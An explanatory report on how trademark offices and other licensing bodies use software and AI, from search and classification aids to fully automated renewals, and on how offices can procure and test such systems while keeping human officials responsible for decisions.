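# Human Responsibility for Automated Decisions in Trademark Registration and Other Public Licensing

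## How a trademark office decides an application

A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that distinguishes one trader's goods or services from another's. A trademark office is the public body that examines applications to register these signs and keeps the register. Registration usually gives the owner an exclusive right to use the sign for the goods and services listed in the application. *Written comments on AI and trademark examination* (Gangjee, 2019) cites a World Intellectual Property Organization estimate of 9.11 million new applications in 2017 and 43.2 million active registrations at 138 offices. Much of the work consists of comparing words, pictures and lists of goods, and offices have handed parts of it to software, including artificial intelligence. The office still exercises public power when it uses software. It can deprive a business of its name by wrongly refusing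 an application, or burden a competitor for a decade by wrongly accepting one. Who is responsible for such errors, and how they are held to account, depends heavily on which step the software performed.

In an invented example, a bakery applies to register BRELLIN, a word it made up, together with a logo, for bread. Another business already owns the registered trademark BRELIN for cakes.

### From filing to renewal

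The office first checks that the application meets the formal requirements. Under Australia's *Trade Marks Act 1995*, an ordinary applicant must have legal personality, supply a representation of the mark and specify the goods or services. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gives a serial number to an application that meets its minimum requirements, then passes it to an examining attorney, the American name for an examiner. According to the timeline in the USPTO's *Application based on use of your trademark in commerce*, an application waits about six to nine months before it reaches the examining attorney.

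Filing gives the bakery no exclusive right, but it sets the bakery's place in the order of applications. An Australian registration counts from the filing date, or from the date of an earlier foreign filing if the applicant claimed priority within six months. China will apply a similar order under its revised Trademark Law. 刘 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *人大常委会丨强化商标管理和保护 商标法完成修订*, that the national legislature's standing committee adopted the law on 26 June 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under Article 35 of the law, reproduced in full in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国商标法》自2027年1月1日起施行* (2026), the earlier of two conflicting applications goes forward. If both are filed on the same day, the application from whoever used the mark first goes forward.

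The office next sorts the goods or services by the Nice Classification, an international list of 34 classes of goods and 11 of services. In Gangjee's example, a seller of toy drones may describe the product in ordinary words but must also place it in Class 28, for games and playthings. The bakery needs Class 30, which covers both bread and cakes. The classes exist largely to help officials and competitors find earlier marks for similar goods, so a wrong class can hide a conflict. In Australia the registrar, who heads the office, decides any dispute about the class, and the applicant cannot appeal that decision under the Act.

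The examiner then searches for earlier marks, both registered and pending. Examiners usually compare how marks look, how they sound and what they mean. A search for the exact string BRELLIN would miss BRELIN, but a search that tolerates a missing letter or compares sounds would find it. Meaning is harder to search for. In another of Gangjee's examples, a plain text search does not connect "H2O" with "water". Logos need a separate comparison of images. Each of these searches produces a list of candidates, and the examiner still has to decide whether any of them prevents registration.

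The examiner considers the search results along with the other legal conditions. According to USPTO guidance for applicants, an examining attorney who finds a problem sends a letter, called an office action, that sets out the reasons for refusal and any technical defects. The applicant has three months to reply and can pay for three more. If the reply doesn't fix every defect, the office issues a final refusal, which the applicant can appeal to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office. China's revised law gives its office nine months to complete the examination.

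An application that passes examination is published before registration so that others can object, which is called opposition. Anyone who expects harm from a US registration has 30 days from publication to oppose it or request more time. In China, according to the text on 党建网, the period is two months, and who can object depends on the ground. Only holders of earlier rights and other interested parties can object that a sign conflicts with an earlier mark, while anyone can object that it is merely descriptive. If the examiner had missed the conflict with BRELIN, its owner could still oppose the bakery's application, provided the owner was watching the gazette.

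If nobody opposes, or the opposition fails, the office registers the mark. In Australia, the registrar has no discretion at this point and "must" register it. The owner then has an exclusive legal right to the mark and can sue infringers. In Australia and China, a registration lasts ten years, and the owner can renew it indefinitely. In the United States, the owner must also generally declare that the mark is in use and supply evidence between the fifth and sixth years and at each ten-year renewal.

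Applicants and owners can lose an application or registration by failing to file a document on time. A US applicant who misses the deadline for a reply abandons the application and has two months from the notice of abandonment to petition for its revival. A Chinese applicant who does not request review within 15 days of a refusal notice is bound by the refusal. In Australia an application lapses if someone opposes it and the applicant files no notice of intention to defend. After registration, the US office cancels a mark if the owner does not file a declaration of use, and the Australian registrar must remove a mark that remains unrenewed six months after expiry. No official weighs the merits of the mark at these points. The steps are easy to program because they depend on dates and filings, but an error can wrongly end someone's rights.

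An office can also revoke a registration it made by mistake. Australia's trademark act lets the registrar revoke a registration that should not have been made, including because of "errors of judgment", if revocation is reasonable in all the circumstances. The registrar must notify the owner of the proposal within 12 months of registration. An owner who has already printed packaging by then bears part of the cost of the error, whether an examiner or a program made it.

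### The two main grounds for refusal

The first ground is lack of distinctiveness, which means buyers would not take the sign as pointing to one trader. Article 17 of China's revised law excludes generic names and signs that directly describe a product's quality, main ingredients, function or other features, unless they have become distinctive through use. In Australia, if a sign has no inherent capacity to distinguish the applicant's goods, the registrar must reject it unless the applicant had used it so much by the filing date that it does in fact distinguish them. If the sign has some capacity but not enough, the registrar weighs that capacity together with actual use, intended use and any other circumstances. FRESH RYE for bread would be hard to register under either law. An examiner would quickly pass BRELLIN because it describes nothing.

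Conflict with an earlier mark is the bakery's real difficulty. Australian law requires rejection when three things are true together:

- The new mark is substantially identical with, or deceptively similar to, another person's registered or pending mark.
- The goods are similar, or the goods and services are closely related.
- The new mark does not have the earlier priority date.

"Deceptively similar" means so close that the mark "is likely to deceive or cause confusion". BRELLIN and BRELIN differ by one letter, and most people would pronounce them alike. The logo changes how the bakery's mark looks but not how customers say it. Bread and cakes are in the same class, but that does not determine whether they are similar. Goods are similar if they are the same or "of the same description". An examiner would probably refuse the application.

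The same Act has exceptions that depend on facts outside the register. If the registrar is satisfied that the bakery has used BRELLIN continuously since before BRELIN's priority date, the earlier registration is not a ground for rejection. The registrar may also accept both marks if their owners have honestly used them at the same time. No search of the register can reveal either fact, so the bakery has to supply the evidence and someone has to assess it.

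Other grounds for refusal include national flags and emblems, scandalous matter and deceptive signs, but distinctiveness and earlier marks illustrate most of what matters for automation. Some questions can be settled by a rule once the facts are known, such as whether the fee has arrived, whether 30 days have passed, or which of two filings came first. Renewal in Australia is also settled by a rule, since the registrar "must" renew when a request meets the formal requirements. Confusion, distinctiveness and the reasonableness of a revocation call for judgment, and two careful examiners can disagree about them. Classification and search involve both rules and judgment. Matching "bread" to an approved list is a look-up, but classifying a new kind of product takes judgment, and someone must decide how loose a search can be before its results become useless.

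After examination, the Australian registrar must accept an application unless satisfied that a ground for rejection exists, so the bakery gets the benefit of the doubt. The registrar also may not reject the application without giving the applicant an opportunity to be heard. A similarity score that puts BRELIN at the top of a list is evidence for a refusal, but the registrar must still be satisfied that a ground for rejection exists.

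### Registration as an administrative licence

An administrative licence is a permission, approval or registration that a public body grants on application under statutory conditions. The classification matters because many countries have general rules for licensing decisions that apply across government. In the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" broadly, at 5 U.S.C. 551(8), to cover any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". The next paragraph extends "licensing" to renewal, denial, revocation and amendment. The original 1946 Act also listed "registration".

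A trademark registration fits those words, though "other form of permission" is a little awkward because nobody in the United States needs a registration to sell bread under a name. *寻求注册与使用在商标确权中的合理平衡* (彭, 2010) explains that an American trademark right comes from using the mark in trade, and that registration proves and strengthens it.

Chinese lawyers have argued at greater length over whether registration counts as a licence. Article 2 of the 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国行政许可法* (2003), the country's general licensing statute, defines a licence as an authority's act of allowing an applicant, after lawful examination, to carry on a specific activity. Registration does not fit this definition well, because a trader can generally use an unregistered mark, except on a small class of goods that the law forbids anyone to sell without a registered one. Scott's *作为规制与治理工具的行政许可* (2014) describes licensing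 as a form of regulation centred on controlling conduct, in which the state gathers information, decides who may enter a market, supervises them and enforces the terms. Registration does not fit this account easily either, because a trademark office does little supervising.

A different theory of licences can include trademarks. 陈 (2004), in *行政许可与个人自由*, treats a licence as the fact that creates a freedom or a property-type right through an administrative procedure. Chinese trademark registration roughly fits this theory, since the exclusive right follows from the office's approval. 李 and 曹 (2014), in *商標權注冊取得制度的改造*, describe two traditions, one in which registration grants the right and one in which it officially confirms an existing right. They find confirmation more persuasive given what a trademark is, and they blame acquisition by registration for encouraging people to grab and hoard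 other traders' marks. 金 (2024), in *从私权视角论我国《商标法》的结构与重构*, argues that the statute as a whole still puts administration ahead of private rights. The court rules summarised in China Justice Observer's *provisions on the trial of administrative cases of trademark authorization and confirmation* (2017) have both "authorization" and "confirmation" in their title, so the courts' terminology leaves the question open.

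The revised law also leaves open whether registration grants the right or recognizes one created by use. Article 5 attaches the exclusive right to approved registration, which suggests a grant, while Article 24 forbids an applicant to pre-empt a mark that someone else already uses with some influence. The grant theory better describes the legal effect of registration in China. If use created the right, the bakery would keep whatever protection its trade had earned after a wrongful refusal. It keeps much less where registration creates the right, so more depends on the official who made the decision or let a system make it.

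### Degrees of automation and kinds of software

Software can enter an application at four degrees of depth. For BRELLIN they would look like this:

1. **Preparation.** The system suggests Class 30 or returns a list of earlier marks that includes BRELIN. An examiner does the rest.
2. **Recommendation.** The system compares the two marks and their goods and proposes refusal. An examiner decides whether to follow.
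3. **Draft for approval.** The system writes the refusal, and an examiner approves, edits or rejects it.
4. **Sole decision.** The system issues the refusal and it takes effect without an official considering the case.

The first three degrees are decision support. Only the last is a fully automated decision, which raises the question of legal authority most directly. Australia's Act, for example, has a separate section on computerised decision-making. The lower degrees are not necessarily safer. A recommendation to refuse at least brings the issue to a person's attention, but if a search tool leaves BRELIN off its list, the examiner may accept BRELLIN without knowing that there was a conflict to consider.

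The kind of software also varies. Fixed-rule software applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as flagging any earlier mark one letter away from the new one. An official can point to the rule and check whether the program applied it correctly. A trained model derives its behaviour from examples, such as pairs of marks that examiners have found similar or dissimilar, and produces a score or label for a new pair. It contains no written rule that explains why BRELLIN and BRELIN are close. The examples also reflect the law under which they were decided. Gangjee warned the USPTO in 2019 that offices wanted each other's past decisions as training data, although the confusion test in the European Union differs perceptibly from the American one. An office that trains a model on foreign decisions may import the foreign test without any legislator choosing to do so.

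A language-model agent, a newer kind of system, combines a large language model, which is trained to generate text, with tools and some freedom to choose the order of its work. Given the bakery's file, an agent might search the register, try other spellings, compare the lists of goods and draft a refusal. It may take different steps with the same file on another day, so an official checking the result needs a record of the searches as well as the draft.

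Any of these kinds of software can work at any of the four degrees. A simple program that renews a registration when the form and fee arrive makes the decision alone. An elaborate agent that drafts the refusal of BRELLIN is still decision support, as long as an examiner considers the case before the letter goes out.

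## What trademark offices have automated

Most AI in trademark offices prepares material for a decision that a person makes. It suggests classes, labels logos, finds earlier marks and warns applicants about problems before they file. Some offices also let software decide alone, but the documented cases run on fixed rules, and most concern company registers rather than trademarks. Preiss (2025) reported in *IP offices relying more on AI* that intellectual property offices in Europe, Asia and elsewhere were rushing to build AI into examination, while their officials wanted human examiners to stay responsible for final decisions. That principle covers only the last step, and systems differ a good deal in when a person looks at the earlier ones.

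### Searching for similar marks

Image search was the first use to spread. Offices had long coded logos by what they showed, such as an ear of wheat, and examiners looked for other marks with the same code. An image-search system takes the picture itself and returns the marks that look most like it. In 2019 the International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents trademark owners and their advisers, sent registries a questionnaire and received nine replies. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by IP Registries* (Butterman, Fernandez Marques and colleagues, 2019) reports that four of the nine (Australia, China, Norway and the European Union) already used AI for image search and the other five were still developing it. Offices in the second group hoped to find marks that share a meaning but not an appearance. Their examiners checked the results and fed corrections back into the algorithms.

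About ten offices had image search running by August 2023, going by the entries that Chester (2023), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by IP Registries*, compiled for INTA from interviews, web research and an international index. The entries describe what each office had installed, and seldom how well it worked. Some of them cover wider search aids as well:

| Office | System, as of 2023 | Input | Output | Who sees the output first |
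|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Graphics search, in official use since January 2019 | A logo | Similar earlier logos | The examiner |
| Malaysia | Image search | A logo | Visually similar marks | The examiner |
| Singapore | Image search on a web portal and a mobile app | An image | Marks similar in look or concept | The public or the examiner |
| United Kingdom | Pre-apply, since October 2020 | A proposed mark | Similar marks and suggested goods and services | The applicant, before filing |
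| Australia | TM Checker, then a pilot | A name or logo | Similar registered marks and possible distinctiveness problems | The applicant, before filing |

South Korea's office also had an image search tool in 2023 and planned a tool for customer service. Japan's office had held a machine-learning competition in 2021 and planned to add the winning models to its image search, but Chester judged that the office was still mostly considering what to use AI for. This information is more than three years old, and the systems have probably changed.

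China's trademark office reported early on that image search had reduced examiners' workload and made their judgments of similar images more consistent, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since examiners who start from the same ranked list will tend to reach the same result. They will also tend to miss the same marks, and these shared omissions are harder to notice than disagreements between examiners.

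The United States started late but then moved quickly. In *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), the law firm Snell & Wilmer reports that Greg Dodson, the deputy commissioner for trademark administration, told a webinar in April 2026 that the trademark side of the USPTO had been "doing basically nothing in the AI space" the previous autumn. The office opened a trial version of its image search on 2 April 2026 (USPTO, *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier*, 2026). The data company Clarivate (2026) supplies the technology. Users log in, upload a picture and get back marks with similar design elements.

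The bakery from the earlier example could run its logo through this search before paying for packaging. No official would see the result. If the search missed a conflict, the bakery would lose some money and time, but the office would not yet have made a mistake about its application, because the examining attorney would still have to look for conflicts later.

### Class ACT

The USPTO's most heavily used new tool, the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool (Class ACT), adds missing labels to the records that searches depend on. The USPTO released it on 19 March 2026 for use on applications waiting for examination. If the bakery had left the class blank, Class ACT would supply one, presumably Class 30. If the logo showed a sheaf of wheat, the tool would add the design search code for that kind of picture. It also generates "pseudo marks", alternative spellings of oddly spelled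 marks, so that a search for "bread for you" could find BRED4U.

Employees used to add all of these labels themselves, and the work had fallen months behind. John Squires, the director of the USPTO, contrasted the old five months with "five minutes or even five seconds". The office blamed the delay on a surge in applications, so applications must have spent most of that time waiting. The gain is still considerable, because each new application with a logo, a strange spelling or no class used to be hard for examiners to find for several months.

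Staff still check the labels, but apparently other people can use them first. The USPTO's launch announcement says that people at the office continue to review the information, while examining attorneys and the public get the benefit "almost instantly". IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* instead says that examining attorneys review Class ACT's output before it becomes operative. The office is the better authority on its own procedure, and its summer update, *Head of the class*, also describes queued records as searchable immediately. Both accounts could be true if IPWatchdog meant only that an attorney confirms the class when the application comes up for examination.

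The order matters because a label on one application affects the outcome of others. Suppose BRELIN were still pending, with the earlier filing date, and Class ACT had assigned its cakes to the wrong class. An examiner who searched Class 30 for conflicts with BRELLIN could miss BRELIN. Correcting the class a week later would not help unless someone ran the search again. The owner of BRELIN might lose the benefit of filing first because of an error in a seemingly routine field.

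On the other hand, BRELIN might previously have sat in the queue with no class at all, and an unchecked label that is usually right is better for searchers than a missing one. How much better depends on how often the labels are wrong and how soon someone corrects them. The USPTO gave neither figure in its launch announcement or its summer update. Kathleen Cooney-Porter, a senior legal adviser at the office, said the output had "a high level of accuracy" but gave no percentage. A single percentage would not be enough, because choosing a class for bread is much easier than deciding which elements of an abstract logo need a code, and an average could hide poor results on the harder task.

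The missing figure matters more because Class ACT handles so many filings. Snell & Wilmer reported that it had processed over 67,000 by the end of April, and the USPTO's summer update put the total at 250,000. If one in a hundred of those applications had a wrong label (a rate chosen only for illustration), 2,500 records would have needed correction. The USPTO calls Class ACT an agent, but the tasks it lists have fixed outputs, and its announcements don't explain how much freedom the system has in carrying them out.

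A fourth part of Class ACT helps applicants before they file. Since late April 2026 the office's online filing system has suggested a written description of a logo and a "color claim", which states the colours that form part of the mark. USPTO's *New Trademark Center features* (2026) presents these suggestions as a way to reduce guesswork and delay. Applicants can edit or delete the text, according to slides the USPTO (2026) showed in March, and the office hopes to send fewer demands for amended descriptions. The applicant is the first person to see the output and has a good reason to read it. But the office aims the feature at people with little filing experience, who are also the most likely to accept a poor description because the office's own website proposed it.

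### Moving files to the right person

Some tools route applications without describing or assessing them. In March 2026 the USPTO was about six months behind in processing statements of use, which applicants file to show they have begun using a mark in trade. It planned to launch a tool called AutoProcessor on 1 April. *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (USPTO, 2026) describes it as an automated tool that gets the statements to examining attorneys more quickly. The attorneys still examine the statements.

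The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trademarks for the whole European Union, has worked on similar sorting. Its annual technical report on 2024 listed the development of a system to allocate cases instantly to teams of examiners. The EUIPO had already told INTA in 2019 that it used AI to group trademarks so that the same examiner could evaluate them. Grouping should make decisions more consistent, but an examiner with a mistaken view can also decide a whole batch wrongly. The examiner sees every file in the batch but has no particular reason to ask how the files were grouped.

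### Predicting objections

Other systems go beyond search results and flag possible problems with an application. They come close to the second degree of automation, recommendation, but the newest ones address the applicant instead of the examiner. The EUIPO launched one of these, Early TM Screening, in November 2025. CITMA's *EUIPO launches new AI-powered screening tool* (2025), from the British institute for trademark attorneys, describes how it works. The user enters a proposed mark and its classes. The system checks for earlier EU trademarks, company names and domain names, and for problems with the mark itself, such as deceptiveness, immorality or a clash with a protected name for a food or wine. It then produces a PDF report of the risks, and the user can go straight to the application form.

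Most of these checks already existed in the EUIPO's filing forms. One of the newest flags marks that merely describe the product, and the office still labels it a beta while collecting feedback. The caution makes sense because the tool has less information than the examiner who later judges the same question.

The EUIPO treats the report as information only and does not promise that a clean result will lead to registration. According to CITMA's *EUIPO will continue to be human-centric says EUIPO Executive Director* (2026), executive director João Negrão told trademark attorneys in April 2026 that humans would continue to make the final decision in any process. This commitment protects everyone who files, but it does little for a small business that reads a mistaken warning and gives up on its name without applying, because no examiner will see the case and there is no refusal to appeal.

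Tools that predict objections for examiners are older. Butterman and colleagues described the Smart Assessment Toolkit, a set of models that IP Australia, the country's intellectual property office, had trained on adverse reports (letters in which examiners object to applications) from 2008 to 2016. The toolkit detected similar earlier marks and predicted objections. Such a model learns from past objections, including mistaken ones, and does not reflect later changes in the law until someone retrains it. Singapore was then working on a "Distinctiveness Checker" that would measure how distinctive a word mark was and suggest supporting evidence. Including the evidence is sensible because it gives examiners something to check, and they can do little with a score alone.

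IP Australia has since put more of its effort into helping applicants. Its filing assistant, introduced in May 2019, helps users choose a mark, drafts the list of goods, runs a search and produces a completed application. At the time, about two thirds of domestic applicants had no lawyer. IP Australia's *Celebrating AI modernisation this Innovation Month* lists TM Checker, once a pilot, as one of the agency's tools, along with language-processing tools for classification and finding precedents.

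Canadian officials told Chester's committee that only the registrar may decide whether a mark can be registered, and that the registrar cannot delegate that power to a machine. Yet since April 2022 Canada's trademark office had used AI to review the lists of goods and services in pending applications and to notify applicants whose lists departed from international standards. The automated letter did not identify which items were at fault. It invited the applicant to review the list, with a lawyer if possible, before an examiner reached the file. The letter did not decide the application, but an applicant might well pay for advice or narrow an acceptable list because of it.

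The USPTO also tried early warnings for patents, but few applicants took part. Its Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot (ASAP!) began in October 2025. According to IPWatchdog, the system searched earlier patent documents using an application's technical class, abstract, description and claims, and the office sent the applicant up to ten ranked results before examination. The applicant didn't have to reply, and could use the list to amend the application or abandon it early. The office waived the $450 fee in March 2026 to attract more petitions to take part. By 16 April it had received 169 and granted 76, while the programme had room for 3,200.

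One attorney who took part complained on IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents were "at best tangentially relevant" and that the other seven were not even close to relevant. The complaint concerns a single application, and dissatisfied users are more likely to comment. The pilot has since closed, and *AI Use at the USPTO*, by the law firm OBWB, notes that little information about it has come out. IPWatchdog contrasts the pilot with Class ACT, which started smoothly, and attributes the difference to the task, because classification has well-defined inputs and answers that people can verify. This explanation has some merit, but the comparison is uneven. Applicants in the pilot could judge the ten documents immediately, whereas the article cites no test of Class ACT's labels.

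### Scout LLM and the drafting of documents

Large language models have made the third degree of automation, a draft that an official approves, technically easy. On 1 July 2026 the USPTO opened its internal tool of this kind, Scout LLM, to every trademark work unit, including examining attorneys. A small group of examining attorneys had already tried Scout, and in March about a quarter of trademark staff had access to a chatbot on the same platform. An employee gives Scout a question or some material, and Scout summarises it, analyses data, researches a topic or drafts text, which that employee is the first to see.

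The office's motto is "Examining attorneys lead, tools support." Its announcement is less definite about what the attorneys may use Scout for. It mentions drafting "selectable content for general audiences", which sounds more like web pages and routine letters than trademark refusals. But summaries and research can directly influence a refusal. If Scout summarised the bakery's evidence of earlier use and left out the oldest invoice, the examining attorney could write the whole refusal personally and still get the case wrong.

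According to OBWB, Scout lets users choose a model made by Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, so two attorneys could give the same evidence to different models and receive different summaries. Anyone reconstructing the decision later would need to know which model the attorney used and what it produced, but the USPTO's announcement does not mention any duty to keep either in the application file.

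Patent examiners had tighter limits. At the time of the April webinar, they could not use generative AI for official examination, though the USPTO had given a tool to their supervisors to gather feedback. Barry Schindler, then deputy commissioner for patents, described narrow trials over the following year in which the software would summarise inventions or match each claim in a patent application to passages in earlier documents. Four conditions were not negotiable: the examiner remains the author of record and final decision-maker, every suggestion must lead back to a specific source, the tool runs in a secure environment, and people can explain and audit what the system does. The source requirement helps a busy examiner most, because following a citation takes much less time than repeating the research.

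By October 2026 the ambition had grown. Schindler, now acting commissioner for patents, expected that AI agents used by examiners could shorten the review process to one year, because examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). On this view, agents would take over preparation and examiners would spend more time with applicants. Whether that happens depends partly on how managers use the hours saved, because examiners who are given more files instead will not make more calls.

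### Decisions without an official

Indonesia has the clearest trademark example of the fourth degree, the sole decision. On 20 October 2022, its office announced that it would approve trademark renewals automatically, and it began doing so that November. The owner submits a form and supporting documents, and the system completes the renewal and issues a notification. Rouse, a law firm that tried the system, confirmed in its *Indonesia Update* (2022) that the process took minutes.

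The system renews a registration only if its details have not changed. An owner with a new name or address must have the register corrected first. This restriction removes most of the need for an official's judgment, because the system only has to compare a form with an existing record. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Indonesia Update* (2022) noted that the office had first automated the approval of copyright registrations. Rules issued in 2026 may have changed the renewal procedure, since Asia IP's *Indonesia introduces significant regulatory update to trademark registration* reports that they speed up renewals substantially.

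Australia began with similarly modest work. INTA's 2019 survey dated the direct use of AI in Australian examination to about November 2018. It reported that address changes and minor formal defects were handled quickly, but that practitioners had encountered "a few anomalies". The plan went back to a public consultation that Patentology (2018), an Australian patent blog, dates to June and July 2015. IP Australia's consultation paper, *Expanded use of automated processes*, proposed automating two kinds of step: simple, high-volume decisions that apply clear rules and need no judgment, and actions that follow automatically from something that has or hasn't happened.

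That second category could include serious events, such as an application lapsing because nobody defends it against an opposition. Parliament later let the registrar use computer programs for decisions in general, and lawyers expected the office to use them only in cases that need little or no judgment, according to AJ Park's *Computerised IP decision-making*. It remains unclear which trademark decisions a computer now makes alone. IP Australia acknowledges using automated decision-making and promises "human oversight", which could mean that an official reads each case or only looks at a monthly report.

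The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) is far more open about its automated decisions. It counts a decision as automated only if no officer approves it. The rules for these decisions come from legislation or settled practice, and PRH works out in advance which facts allow automation and which rule it out. Cases that don't meet the conditions go to an officer. For each procedure, PRH publishes a deployment decision that gives the conditions and reasons.

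The published decisions concern business registers. PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024) approved the automatic handling of changes to contact details, which had been running since 2 November 2009, long before Finland had a general law on automated decisions. Another 2024 PRH decision allowed the system, from 6 May that year, to order the removal of companies and cooperatives from the trade register for failing to report who ultimately owns or controls them. Since 27 January 2025, a further PRH decision (2025) has also allowed it to charge a penalty to companies that ignore a request to supply a missing address. These decisions qualify for automation because the facts are easy to establish, even though the consequences can be serious: removal from the trade register is much worse for a business than waiting for a trademark.

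The same office uses AI in a supporting role in trademark work. Its chief information officer, Sari Kuisma-Kari, told the Finnish entrepreneurs' federation that AI helps with classification and image search, while automation suits clear, rule-based tasks that need no case-by-case discretion. Yrittäjät's *How the Tax Administration and PRH use AI* (2026) also reports that PRH has started groundwork on a platform for AI agents. For now, the simpler rule-based software has more power than the trained models, since it can remove a company from the register while they can only suggest how to classify goods such as bread.

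PRH also tells companies when it has registered their annual accounts without an officer's involvement. Its *Automated decision-making when financial statements are filed with the Finnish Trade Register* explains that the register extract a company receives after filing shows whether the registration was automatic and where to read more about the procedure.

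## Buying AI systems for public decisions

A trademark office that buys its software stays responsible for every refusal and registration, but the supplier may hold the information needed to defend or correct them. Suppose an office registers BRELLIN because a purchased search tool left BRELIN off its list, and the owner of BRELIN complains. The office needs to know which version of the tool ran that day, what list it returned and whether the same fault affected other searches. It can find out only if the contract requires the supplier to keep those records and hand them over. Adding such a term later usually costs money, because by then the office depends on the tool.

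American agencies work under two memoranda that Russell Vought issued on 3 April 2025 as head of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises them. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, sets the rules for purchasing. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21, covers the use of AI and adds some recommendations on procurement. M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to the market from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts they renew after that. It exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A trademark search tool built on AI is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because the AI is the reason for buying it.

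### Deciding what to ask for

An office that builds its own AI tool has the code, but the tool may still perform poorly. The USPTO built a system to classify patent applications by technology, largely halted it because it performed poorly, and contracted the work out in October 2022. *USPTO Hour Artificial Intelligence* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025), a public briefing given in June 2025, listed automatic classification among the office's current AI tools. It also described a tool built in-house that checks the codes applicants put on their documents, about 18 million a year, and that was reducing the office's dependence on contractors. Checking a proposed code is much easier than classifying a new invention. Whoever writes the software, the office needs to test it on cases with known answers to learn which tasks it can do.

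Under M-25-22, an agency first brings together people who know about purchasing, technology, privacy, law and civil rights. They list the system's foreseeable uses and make an initial judgment on whether any is high-impact, the category that carries extra federal duties. For a trademark tool, the group would also need an experienced examiner, who knows which kinds of missed marks cause trouble later. Listing foreseeable uses is worthwhile because a tool can easily acquire new ones. For example, an office might buy an image search tool for applicants, and its examiners might come to rely on it.

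The USPTO took an early step towards buying AI tools in June 2025, when it posted a request for information, which surveys the market without inviting bids. Jamison (2025), in *USPTO Issues RFI for AI Tools for Enhanced Patent & Trademark Processes*, reported that the office wanted to shorten waiting times, protect applicants' data and have a feedback system for improving the tools. All the uses detailed in the slides by Holcombe and colleagues concerned patents. In one, the system would analyse an application and draft objections and rejections. In another, the examiner would supply the legal analysis and the system would turn it into a complete letter.

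In both uses an examiner approves the final draft, but checking it takes different work. An examiner who has already done the analysis can see at once whether the letter matches it, while one who receives a finished analysis must either repeat the work or trust it. The slides call for a tool that can "properly determine" objections but don't define how to measure "properly", so a supplier could not tell from them how many wrong objections the office would tolerate.

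The office also wanted low-cost or free tools, with "non-monetary considerations" as part of the deal, while keeping the rights to any resulting data, models and code. These aims conflict because a supplier that takes no money will want something else, perhaps publicity or data. An office that pays nothing also has no payment to withhold when the tool fails a test. Free trials are useful for market research but a poor basis for a system that examiners will use every day.

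In November 2025 the office asked vendors for a word and image search tool, and it amended the request on 4 December. The notice (USPTO, 2025) requires certification under FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services, and leaves all other requirements to an attached statement of work. Certification gives some assurance that outsiders cannot easily access the bakery's unpublished logo, but it does not indicate whether the tool would find BRELIN.

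Two requests followed in April 2026. USPTO's *Examination and Attorney Assistant Examination Quality Review* (2026) sought tools that suggest a search strategy for each new application, spot formal and legal problems, put a checklist into the examining attorneys' software and track whether they resolve each item. Govly's *USPTO Seeks FedRAMP-Certified AI/ML Solutions for Trademark Examination Quality Review* (2026), a summary on a contract-listing site, adds drafting office actions and a review before publication, and mentions transparency as a requirement. If the office bought one product for both drafting and review, the same gap in the product's knowledge could cause an error in the draft and prevent the review from catching it. Buying separate products, or at least testing each function separately, would reduce that risk.

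The USPTO also wanted the tools to search the web for evidence supporting refusals. For FRESH RYE, such a search would find bakers who use the words as a description. It might miss evidence that customers know FRESH RYE as the name of one bakery, which could decide the case the other way. The office could correct this by adding one line to the requirements that tells vendors the tools must search for evidence on both sides.

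The other request, USPTO's *Fraud Identification, Unsupervised AI, and Preventing Impersonations* (2026), covered monitoring accounts for unusual filing behaviour, checking attorneys' credentials with state bar associations, detecting credit card misuse and picking out high-risk applications for administrative review. "Unsupervised" here means that a system looks for patterns without examples labelled by people, not that nobody oversees it. Such a system can detect a new kind of fraud, but the office has no ready list of right answers to test it against. It may also flag legitimate filings, such as forty applications from a law firm on the day a client launches a product line. The office can still measure how many flagged applications its reviewers clear and how long those applicants wait, as long as its requirements make the system record each flag and the reason for it.

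### Testing a system whose code the office cannot see

The April requests set out four stages: a questionnaire, concept papers with prototypes, a choice of finalists, and the formal competition. The prototype stage gives the office its best chance to learn how well a system works, provided that the office chooses the test cases, because a supplier demonstrating a search tool will naturally choose marks that the tool finds. M-25-22 requires agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and recommends demonstrations under conditions close to real use.

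Suppliers seldom let a buyer inspect the code or the model. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 deals with this directly. An agency that can't get at the code, the model or the data must test in another way before deployment, for example by sending queries and observing the output, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and receiving the results. A trademark office could use the same method for any search tool, whether or not the use counts as high-impact:

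1. Staff collect pairs of marks that are known to conflict, such as BRELLIN and BRELIN.
2. They load a copy of the register and enter the later mark from each pair, as an examiner would.
3. They note whether the earlier mark appears among the results that an examiner would realistically read, say the first 100.
4. They divide the number of conflicts found by the number tested. The result is the tool's recall.

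If the tool finds 950 of 1,000 conflicts, its recall is 95%. The true figure is probably between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%, assuming that the test cases resemble ordinary work. The office should also count irrelevant results, because a tool could find every conflict by returning the whole register. It needs separate figures for spelling, sound, meaning and images, since an overall score can hide a weakness in one of them.

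Choosing test cases is harder than calculating the score. Past refusals are an obvious source, but they contain only conflicts that an earlier search found, so a new tool that resembles the old one will score well on them. Successful oppositions and cancellations are worth adding because many involve earlier marks that an examiner overlooked or misjudged. Examiners can also invent pairs to cover new kinds of mark. Even a good test set won't show why a tool fails, and it can easily miss a rare fault, but it lets an office compare suppliers without asking for their code.

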